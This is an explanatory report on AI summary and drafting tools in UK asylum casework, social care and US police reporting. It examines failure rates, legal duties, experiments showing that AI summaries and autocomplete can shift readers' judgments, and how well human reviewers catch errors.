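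The evaluators interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt that it had influenced their decisions. The pilot did not test whether decisions on the same claims would have differed without the tool. Although a caseworker can report that a summary persuaded her, she can't identify information it left out if she never read that information.

The Home Office warned that the pilots were small and recommended fixing known limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. It was less careful in its conclusion. It wrote in the executive summary that the tools "did not appear" to affect the quality of decisions, but in the conclusion it wrote that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality".

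### Checks since the rollout

Since the rollout, specialists have checked only a sample of the summaries. Of the 203 they checked between April and July 2026, 45 (22 per cent) failed. Illingworth reports that 139 passed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Failed or flagged summaries go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners give failure rates of 22 per cent at the first stage and 15 per cent at the second, and consider both significantly higher than the 9 per cent in the pilot.

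Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, probably between 17 and 28 per cent of all summaries would fail at the first stage, and between 10 and 20 per cent would have that failure confirmed by a second review. But the specialists applied a different standard from the one used in the pilot.

In the pilot, missing information was enough reason to withdraw a summary. In the live test, according to the Home Office description quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score it for relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. A specialist could therefore pass a summary of Ms Amin's interview that never mentions the school. Another might fail the same summary as not useful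 because they think the school is central to the case.

This makes the two rates hard to compare. The live rate may be higher partly because specialists now fail summaries that are accurate but unhelpful. It may also be too low, because some omissions that would have counted in the pilot no longer do. The Home Office could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the relevance scores it already collects.

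The widely reported figure that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The calculation instead uses the average number of cases it handles, 17,515 a month, or about 70,000 in four months. That probably overstates the number of summaries. In an answer of 20 April in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office said that it had not yet rolled out the summary tool, so caseworkers had it for little more than three of the four months. If they received 35,000 summaries, the specialists checked 0.6 per cent.

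A check of 203 summaries is enough to show that failures are common, so the exact share matters less than it seems. But it does not protect applicants whose summaries nobody checked. In the pilot, a specialist who found a faulty summary kept it away from the caseworker. If specialists had checked only 203 of 35,000 summaries, and 15 per cent of the total were faulty, they would have found about 30 faulty summaries and caseworkers would have received about 5,000.

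Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Given the failure rate, they seem either to rarely notice faults or to rarely report them. The Home Office also has a mandatory monthly check on whether caseworkers have read all the evidence. The check doesn't cover the summary, but it may be the most useful safeguard, since a faulty summary does little harm to an applicant whose caseworker has read the whole transcript carefully. How much the check protects applicants depends on how the checkers find out what a caseworker has read.

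The search tool has no equivalent programme of checks, and Turley confirmed in August that testing had stopped. Tuckett's inspectors had found that its effectiveness and reliability "varied". In their survey, 138 caseworkers rated the AI tools they had used, which for most meant the search tool. Seventy-two agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information, 21 disagreed and the rest were neutral.

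It isn't clear that the tools have made the asylum system faster either. Open Rights Group calculated that initial decisions per month since April 2026 averaged about 42 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29 per cent. These figures show that saving minutes on a transcript need not lead to quicker decisions. They are not evidence that the tools slow people down, because a smaller backlog or a loss of staff could explain them.

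The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit, saying the tools are still in "early deployment and iteration". Open Rights Group wants it to suspend both tools and has called for the borders inspector to examine them.

### Targets and shortcuts

Tuckett's inspection ran from June to December 2025, before the rollout of the summary tool, but it gives a good idea of conditions in the offices that later received the tool. In the survey, 211 of 252 caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised quantity of output, and five said quality. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months. The main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years.

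These findings can support arguments for or against AI summaries. Human casework was poor enough that a good summary might improve it. In some of the files inspectors examined, interviewers had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. A decisive fact can therefore be missing from the transcript before any AI system processes it. A new recruit with little training might also miss a point that a decent summary would have shown her. But a caseworker who is behind on her targets is unlikely to use the 23 minutes she has saved to reread the transcript.

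The inspectors also found that staff had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had addressed these cases. Such use complicates the proposal to suspend the official tools. Suspension would end the known faults, but some caseworkers with the same targets might turn to general chatbots, and the Home Office would know even less about the results. Suspension would probably require lower targets or more staff.

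### The legal opinion of March 2026

Open Rights Group published a joint legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, seven months before its report on the live checks. According to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, lawyers at Cloisters Chambers and Doughty Street Chambers wrote the opinion. It is advice to a campaign group that wants the tools stopped, and it is not legally binding. The lawyers wrote it before the summary tool's rollout, relying mainly on the published evaluation of the pilot.

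Their simplest argument is about fairness. They consider that applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. In their view, failing to tell applicants is "likely to be unlawful". The Home Office could answer that caseworkers have always made private notes on interviews, and that applicants have no general right to see them. But a caseworker's own notes record what she has read, whereas she may read an AI summary instead of the transcript. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far summaries replace transcripts in practice. Disclosure would also be easy and effective, because Ms Amin would need about a minute to notice that the summary doesn't mention the school.

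The lawyers base their points about accuracy partly on data protection law. They argue that the Home Office breaches it if the tool summarises someone's personal data inaccurately and that person has no explanation of the tool or no chance to correct the errors. They expect errors because language models can invent facts, miss things that a speaker only implies, and neglect the middle of a long text, such as page 31 of a 50-page transcript. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that applicants whose first language is not English face a further risk of being misinterpreted. A newer model than GPT-4o might well do better on all of this, but the Home Office would have to test it on real transcripts to find out.

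Errors and omissions can also make the decision unlawful. In *Karanakaran* (2000), the Court of Appeal said that people who decide asylum claims must "take everything material into account". If the caseworker relied on the summary and never considered the school, Ms Amin could argue that the caseworker had ignored relevant evidence, much as she could if an official had left the school out of a briefing. If the summary gave a false account of the arrest, she could argue that the refusal rested on a material error of fact. To make either argument, she would need some evidence of what the caseworker had relied on.

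The duty to inquire avoids that problem because it concerns the Home Office's decision to use the tools, so nobody has to prove that any particular summary was wrong. English lawyers call it the *Tameside* duty, after a 1970s case. It requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before making a decision. The opinion describes a heightened duty to find out how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, whether they are biased and whether there are alternatives.

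The Home Office can say in its defence that it ran a pilot with comparison groups and has checked a sample of live summaries. Courts also tend to leave a public body some freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough. But the Home Office's position has become weaker since the lawyers wrote. In March it could point to a pilot in which specialists had removed the faulty summaries. It now knows that a substantial share of live summaries fail its own test, and a court might reasonably ask what it did with that information.

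The criticism on equality is weaker as it stands. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to avoid discrimination, and the lawyers say they can't be satisfied that the Home Office did so because it has not published an equality assessment. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the department completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots and intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in operation. Compliance depends mainly on what the department considered, so an unpublished assessment may be adequate. The more serious objection is that the pilot was too small to test for differences between most groups of applicants. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the same duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased.

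Many applicants are trying to escape torture or inhuman treatment, and Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous examination of such claims. The lawyers doubt an examination would be rigorous enough if the tools created a risk of overlooking important facts and the Home Office lacked adequate safeguards.

According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the people who wrote the opinion say that applicants could use it to challenge decisions. But applicants don't know about the tools, which makes a challenge difficult. Unlike many people in Mr Hale's position, they do know what they said in the interview, and this can give them a clue. Ms Amin may notice that her refusal letter never mentions the school. She can't tell from the letter whether the caseworker missed it or thought it unimportant, but she can usually appeal to a tribunal and explain its importance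 to a judge. The appeal may correct the decision in her case, after a long wait. The Home Office won't learn that the summary was at fault unless someone checks, and Tuckett found that the department had been unable to give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes since it changed computer systems.

### The caseworker's role and the rules on automated decisions

The Home Office's main reply to its critics is that trained caseworkers decide claims and the tools only assist them. In an answer of 13 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that "AI technology does not make decisions on Asylum applications". He said the Home Office had designed the search tool so that caseworkers cannot decide a claim using that tool alone. The department describes the summary tool in the same way.

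This accurately describes who decides, and it has legal consequences. Britain's safeguards for automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in taking the decision. An asylum caseworker can read the transcript, question the evidence and reject whatever the summary implies. Even the pilot caseworkers who had summaries spent an average of about 49 minutes on a transcript, so their involvement was more than a formality. The applicant therefore has no right under those rules to learn about the AI or to contest its part in the decision.

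Whether software or a caseworker makes the decision has an unusually large legal effect in asylum cases, because a claim normally involves sensitive data, such as the applicant's religion or political opinions, and Britain sets tighter limits on automated decisions that use such data. The Home Office would have to satisfy those limits if it let software refuse Ms Amin, but not if a caseworker refused her after reading the software's summary of her interview.

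Alsherif and Deen argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that a human signature does not solve the problem, because the tools generate text that the caseworker reads before deciding. They add that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original material. Ministers' assurance that caseworkers read everything doesn't quite contradict this, because a caseworker can read a 50-page transcript and a one-page summary without comparing them, then write the decision with only the summary in front of her.

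To bring these decisions under the rules, someone would need to show that caseworkers regularly decide without reading beyond the summary. Records of which documents they open, and for how long, would be good evidence for or against this. The EU's rules might be no easier to apply to the summary tool, since the draft guidelines on the AI Act exempt "neutral summaries for the file" in asylum cases.

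### The AI Playbook and the algorithm register

Two sets of government standards apply to the tools even though a caseworker makes the decision. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, contains ten principles for public bodies that use AI. These bodies should know a system's limitations, keep meaningful human control "at the right stage", choose the right tool for the job and be open about what they are doing. They should also have an oversight board and documented procedures for reviewing AI systems and escalating problems. The Playbook is guidance, not legislation, but the lawyers think courts could use it to interpret a department's legal duties.

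The words "at the right stage" are particularly relevant to upstream influence. The person who signs a refusal has control at the last stage, whereas the specialists who screened summaries in the pilot had it earlier, before a faulty summary could affect anyone's view of the case. The Home Office gave up that earlier control when it moved from a few hundred cases to many thousands, presumably because screening would have taken up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

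According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The timing excuses the pilots, which ended two months before the Playbook appeared, but not the rollouts, which came five and fourteen months after it.

The lawyers also point out that the Home Office has given no public sign that it considered a solution without generative AI. The interviewer and the applicant could, for example, agree a one-page list of the main facts at the end of the interview. This would lengthen the interview and depend on a good interpreter, but the applicant would see the list, and Ms Amin could ask the interviewer to add the school.

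The other standard is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, whose public register is meant to include tools with a significant influence on decisions. Neither asylum tool is on the register. Illingworth found only one Home Office entry, about visitor visas. Other public bodies, such as the schools inspectorate and the courts and prosecution services, have listed summarisers, though. The department says development of the asylum tools began before the standard became mandatory and it is completing the records "retrospectively".

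That promise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tools do not influence decisions, since the main reason to put a tool of this kind on the register is that it significantly influences them. Norris himself said AI would give caseworkers information that "further informs outcomes".

Ms Amin's lawyer could learn from a record that the tool exists, what it summarises and which risks the department has identified, but not whether the Home Office had used AI on her claim. The lawyer could then ask for the summary and compare it with the transcript before the appeal.

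## Experiments on whether AI summaries and wording change judgments

In the asylum pilot, none of the caseworkers interviewed felt that AI summaries had influenced their decisions. People rarely know what they would have decided if they had read something else, but experimenters can find out by giving comparable groups different versions of the same material.

Three findings in this research are easy to confuse: an AI's output is slanted, a reader's view moves, and a decision changes. Suppose a caseworker privately rates each benefit claim out of 100 and grants those that reach 50. Slanted summaries lower her rating of one claim from 80 to 70 and of another from 52 to 42. Her view moves equally in both cases, but only the second claimant loses a benefit. If she ignores the wording, the summaries are still slanted, but no claimant is worse off.

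### The same notes with the gender changed

Before an English council arranges care for an older person, a social worker assesses the person's needs and writes a description of them. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether language models summarise these descriptions differently for men and women. He took the notes on 617 older people from a London council's records and produced two versions of each, identical except for gender. He left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because changing the pronouns would not have made the cases comparable.

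Four models then summarised both versions. Llama 3, from Meta, and Gemma, from Google, dated from 2024, and two models from 2019, BART and T5, served as benchmarks. With six different length limits, this gave 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* mistakenly gives the larger figure as the number of pairs.)

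Rickman scored the tone of every summary with two programs that rate text as positive or negative. He discarded a third program because it scored the original notes differently when only the gender changed. He compared the scores for men and women using a mixed-effects regression that accounted for the note, the model and the length limit. He also counted words on themes such as physical health, and used chi-squared tests to check whether the differences were larger than expected by chance. Since he tested thousands of individual words, he corrected for false positives and accepted a word only if a separate regression also identified it.

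Gemma treated men and women differently, and Llama 3 did not.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone, which puts women at a disadvantage when a council allocates care according to need. Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more often for women, typically in sentences about how well they managed.

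On average the gap is small. For physical health, it is about one extra word in every five or six summaries of men. But some pairs of summaries differ much more. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. A care manager who read only the second summary could reasonably give her lower priority.

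The difference comes mainly from omissions. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of nearly 1.6 million opportunities, in which any of the models named a condition that was not in the notes. So Gemma was replacing women's illnesses with vaguer phrases rather than inventing illnesses for men. For example, it wrote "subsequent health complications" for delirium, a chest infection and Covid. It also tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and men's by describing the person. When the limit is 50 tokens (fewer than 40 words), such an opening may displace a diagnosis.

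Llama 3's clean result has some limits. Rickman used Llama 3 to tidy the notes and swap the genders before he tested it. This is a slight weakness in the test, but it can't explain Gemma's results, because Gemma received the same matched pairs. He also cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so a model's result on one kind of document may not hold for another.

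The notes were 200 to 500 words long, far shorter than a full care record, but about 400 artificial notes produced the same pattern. The models are now old. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's response that Gemma had reached its third generation. A newer version may well be fairer, but confirming that would require repeating the test.

Rickman measured differences in the text of summaries but did not test whether they changed people's decisions about care. He thinks the differences could affect how urgent a case looks and how much care a person receives. An in-person assessment should correct some first impressions, but he thinks it is optimistic to expect it to correct them all.

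### Social workers who check AI notes

More than half of English councils use language models in social work, according to Lepone (2025). In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, writes that 85 local authorities used the same transcription tool in 2025. Such tools record a conversation and turn it into notes or a summary. Rickman's results apply to a council only if its tool behaves like Gemma. Parker reports that councils have no detailed comparisons of the tools' accuracy or bias, so they have little means of knowing whether theirs does.

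The institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who use these tools. The researcher Oliver Bruff described the findings in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most interviewees said the tools saved time, and many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. But one tool had recorded suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage. Other records focused on the weather or a pet rather than on how the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

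Social workers are responsible for checking these records. Some spend two minutes looking for glaring errors, while others go through every line and save no time. None said that AI errors had got into their own records, but some had seen possible errors in their colleagues' records, so some are presumably overestimating how well they check.

A social worker who attended the meeting can notice an omission, but a manager or court reading the record later can't. Slanted wording is hard to notice even for someone who was there. Parker says that low-level but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. In pairs of summaries like Rickman's, spotting the bias would be nearly impossible, because the social worker sees an accurate summary about a woman and never sees what the model would have written about a man.

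Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, said at the same webinar that he thinks of the tool as a Dictaphone with a typist built in. His staff have to edit every note, and their managers carry out further checks. The comparison fits transcription better than summaries, because summarizing involves deciding what to leave out, which a typist doesn't do.

### Product reviews and purchases

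In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each source and each summary positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86 per cent of cases on average. In 5.94 per cent, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning of the source than to the middle.

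Some, though not all, of the label changes counted in the 21.86 per cent come from summaries that are arguably fair. In one example, a customer praises a tablet at length and then says she is returning it because the storage is too small. The labelling model rated her review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary mentions both the good points and the return, and many readers would say it got the gist right.

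That version of the work did not test any readers. Researchers at the same university later had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the originals. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says this made customers "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62 per cent more likely.

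The effect is large partly because of how the researchers chose the material. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that they looked for extreme cases, such as summaries that turned clearly negative reviews into positive ones. In the 2025 paper, the models did this to only about 1 to 2 per cent of Amazon reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people a little less keen to buy. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can change a reader's decision, at least a hypothetical one about shopping. It can't show how many decisions a benefits office's ordinary summaries would change.

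### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A caseworker may also write her reasons with an AI system that suggests the next words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

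This result alone is weak evidence of persuasion, because a person who accepts a few suggestions out of laziness will end up with a paragraph that agrees with those suggestions. These participants were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion, which is better evidence of persuasion.

A larger study in 2026 found the same kind of shift. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract, which covers two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results later. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the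 assistant's position, and Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Their attitudes shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It studied how people write with an opinionated AI assistant and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers moved from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion has spent a moment considering it instead of looking for her own idea. Das and colleagues suspected a similar shift in the work of Canadian officials.

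It is hard to say how far this applies to a benefits office. Most people already have some opinion about the death penalty, but a caseworker has none about Mr Hale until she opens his file, so she might be easier to influence. She also has rules to apply and has written hundreds of these letters, which might make her harder to influence. The length of a suggestion probably matters too. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, notes earlier findings that longer suggestions may have a greater effect on the opinions people express. A complete draft refusal is about as long as a suggestion can get. But these experiments measured what people wrote and said they believed, not how they voted or decided claims.

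### Faces and donations

Automation bias is easiest to measure when people can accept or reject the AI's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed participants groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. After answering, participants saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in about 33 per cent of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3 per cent of those in which it matched. Working with the biased AI also made their own judgments more biased.

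These people had seen all the evidence and committed to an answer, yet they still gave way to the AI in a third of the disagreements. The AI therefore hardly determined the results. The stakes were low, though, and people give up a guess about faces more easily than a judgment they have to defend in a refusal letter.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested whether advice changed a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the question with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some decided alone. The final sample of 572 included the people who acted as advisers. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither kind changed the donations.

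This null result has limits too. With at most 150 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more. The participants who received advice had also stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Still, the experiment shows why influence shouldn't be inferred from popularity. A manager can't learn whether an AI tool affects outcomes from a survey in which caseworkers say they like it.

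| Study | Was the output slanted? | Did the reader's view move? | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Yes for Gemma, no for Llama 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alessa and colleagues | Yes, in up to a fifth of summaries | Not tested | Not tested |
| UC San Diego, 70 readers | Yes, because researchers picked extreme cases | Not measured separately | Yes, but only hypothetical purchases |
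| Writing experiments of 2023 and 2026 | Yes, by design | Yes | Not tested |
| Glickman and Sharot | Yes | Yes | Answers changed, with little at stake |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Not the question | Not the question | No |

No row in the table has a clear "yes" in all three columns for a decision with real consequences. There is fairly good evidence that slanted text can influence people, but the claim that it changes officials' decisions is mostly inferred from studies of shoppers and opinion surveys. The donation experiment shows why that inference might fail.

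### Documents that never reach the reader

These experiments mainly changed what people read about a subject or which answer they saw, whereas Mr Hale's caseworker never saw the page that mattered. Missing such a page clearly can change a decision, but it is unknown how often a search leaves one out.

Wang and colleagues found in their product experiment that the order of documents can matter even when none are left out. A search tool can therefore influence a reader both by which documents it selects and by how it ranks them.

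Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Governing Demographic Bias Across AI Retrieval Systems*, measured racial bias in a law enforcement setting at three points: how the system represents data, what it retrieves and how it ranks the results. The amount of bias depended on where they measured it, which matters to anyone checking a search tool. They tested the system, not the people who use it.

Suppose 40 documents in an archive are relevant to a case, and 20 of them favour the claimant. The search finds all 20 unfavourable documents but only 10 favourable ones. The ranking step then mixes the 30 documents fairly. An auditor who examines only the ranking will find nothing wrong, although half of the claimant's evidence is missing.

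### Tools that improve judgments

AI can also improve what people know and decide. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four South Korean social workers for two weeks. The social workers reported that it brought up information they had missed while interviewing clients, the opposite of what happened to Mr Hale. Reports from four people are slim evidence, though.

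Even a tool that narrows a person's options can improve their decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine offers a short list of possible answers, which is guaranteed to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the list has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a human chooses from the list. For certain tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people with a free choice.

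This kind of upstream influence works because somebody has measured how often the right answer is left out. Mr Hale's search tool also narrowed 140 pages to eight, but without such a guarantee. A guarantee is harder to provide in practice for a benefits file, which may contain several decisive facts that nobody has labelled, than for a multiple-choice question with one correct answer that people can check.

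Better average accuracy can also hide a bias towards one answer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,277 people used AI explanations to help them judge whether texts were written by a human or an AI. In a pilot, the researchers had noticed that some kinds of explanation seemed to favour the answer "human", so their analysis allowed the effect of an explanation to differ between human and AI texts. The study used equal numbers of each. If an explanation makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to answer "human", accuracy rises by 10 points on the human texts and falls by 10 on the AI texts, so the average does not change. An agency that reports only overall accuracy could miss that a tool makes refusal more likely for every claim.

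### Warnings, instructions and checks

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI might be biased or might misinform them, but in the 2026 writing experiments this did not meaningfully reduce the shift in their attitudes, according to Particle.news. Most participants thought the AI's suggestions were reasonable, which makes a general warning hard to act on, and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

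Telling people afterwards may not help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study with 2,012 participants, people chose a book while shopping and later learned about the attempt to influence them. The share who kept their choice fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment, and the smallest drop could have been due to chance. This suggests that an office can't count on undoing a tool's influence by disclosing it after a caseworker has made up her mind. It doesn't prove that the influence persisted, though, because many people may simply have liked the book.

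Instructing a model to summarise faithfully has had mixed results. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making the output more faithful, and none fixed every problem. One prompt told the model to be an unbiased summariser, omit nothing and keep the text's sentiment. With Llama 3, it slightly reduced changes of tone in the news interviews but slightly increased them in the Amazon reviews. It also raised the share of reviews whose summary favoured the beginning from 7 to 22.9 per cent. Another method, which summarised the beginning, middle and end of each review separately, improved overall coverage but roughly doubled that share, to 15.1 per cent. An agency that adds "be neutral" to its prompt needs to test the summaries again, because the instruction may make them worse.

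Other remedies focus on the people who review the output. Sterz and colleagues report that training them and showing them how confident the system is can help, but not consistently. Reviewers can also trust a system too little and override correct results, so a remedy that only makes them more suspicious would replace one kind of mistake with another.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is a stronger measure. People in Glickman and Sharot's experiment did this and still often changed their minds, but the procedure recorded their first judgments. A benefits office could do the same by having the caseworker read the file and note her view before the recommendation appears. The office would lose most of the time the tool saves, and the procedure would be pointless if she formed her first view from an AI summary.

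The remaining safeguard is checking the summary against the original, which councils and ministers usually promise and people evidently value. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Jed Meers of the University of York explained at the CELCIS webinar that each carer read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and had the summary checked, or used the tool with no mention of a check. When no check was mentioned, ratings fell sharply on almost every aspect of fairness. Carers rated the checked AI version higher than handwritten notes on whether the council would have enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on being treated as a person.

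The carers were judging a promise to check the records, and the experiment did not test whether such checks catch errors. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews, checking could mean two minutes of skimming or several hours of work. Parker writes that it is unclear how much checking these records need or how well the current approach works. She wants councils to protect the time that the tools save so that social workers can spend some of it on checking.

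## AI-drafted police reports and the duty to keep the first draft

Since 1 January 2026, police in California who use AI to write a report have had to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report. Outsiders can then compare the two to see what the police changed. They can rarely make this comparison in other cases, though ministers and councils often promise that a person will check what an AI system has written.

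### From a recording to a signed report

Axon, an American company that sells police body cameras and Tasers, launched the best-known tool of this kind, Draft One, in 2024. Hundreds of US police departments now use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026).

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against such tools, examined Axon's manuals and police departments' records to find out how Draft One works. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera but does not use the video. A variant of ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a narrative. The draft has bracketed placeholders where the officer can add what she saw, but she can delete them instead. She edits the text, signs an acknowledgement that she has reviewed it, and copies it into the department's records system. Fradella and White report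 that officers trying out the tool in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10 per cent of a narrative themselves.

In an invented case, Officer Lane responds to an argument between two neighbours. She asks Mr Doyle whether he pushed his neighbour, and he says, "Yeah, yeah, but listen," meaning only that he has heard the question. The AI draft records that Doyle "confirmed" the push. It omits that the neighbour was blocking Doyle's front door, because nobody said so aloud.

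Officer Lane is better placed to catch these faults than Mr Hale's caseworker was, because she was there.

### One report, several decisions

A prosecutor who reads "confirmed" may charge Mr Doyle with assault. A judge may rely on the same word when deciding whether to hold him before trial, and his lawyer may read it as an admission and advise him to plead guilty. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the police report is often the only official account of an incident. Nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so there may never be a trial where someone plays the recording.

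The prosecutor, the judge and the defence lawyer make separate decisions, but they may agree only because they have all read the same sentence in the AI-drafted police report. None of them has used AI, so a rule that covers automated decisions, or even every decision made with an AI tool, would not apply to the prosecutor's decision.

The report also influences Officer Lane. Officers typically reread their reports before they testify, sometimes years after the event. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist Ian Adams argues that officers remember an incident better if they wrote the report themselves. If he is right, Lane may have little except the AI's sentence to remind her what Doyle said when she testifies.

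### Whether reviewers notice the mistakes

Some errors are easy to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* mentions a Utah draft in which an officer turned into a frog, reportedly because a film was playing in the background. Other errors look normal. Fradella and White describe an Australian test of Draft One on a past case, in which the tool wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life. The reviewing officer caught the error: on the recording, the woman had said there were no threats.

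Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced police officers to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text. Officers who had attended the incident might do better.

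Supervisors provide a second check. In a later experiment, Adams and colleagues gave 92 supervisors, most of them experienced in approving reports, 80 reports without saying which ones officers had written with AI. The set included 20 Draft One reports, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, and the supervisors could not tell which ones these were. They rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but their ratings showed no difference in overall quality.

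The finding on accuracy is suggestive but not strong. Supervisors rated six qualities. If AI affected none of them and the ratings were unrelated, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a gap this convincing. All six ratings were less favorable to the AI reports, which is some evidence of a real difference, but a reader who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how accurate it was.

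The managers approved about 22 per cent of the reports whether or not AI had helped to write them, even though they rated the AI reports as less complete, a predictable fault in a tool that works only from a transcript. The ACLU takes the result to mean that AI does not fool experienced managers, but that interpretation is generous to them.

Departments mostly bought these tools for speed. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested for time savings at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, in a randomised trial covering 85 officers and 755 reports. Adams says Axon had advertised a saving of 82 per cent, but the trial found none. About half the officers nevertheless believed the tool had saved them time. That makes it hard to trust studies that rely on officers' own estimates, such as *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), where users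 of a different system claimed to save about 22 minutes a report.

Officers took as long with the tool as without it, which is not entirely bad news, because they presumably spent some of that time reading and correcting the AI's draft. Checking whether they did would require seeing that draft.

### Drafts that disappeared

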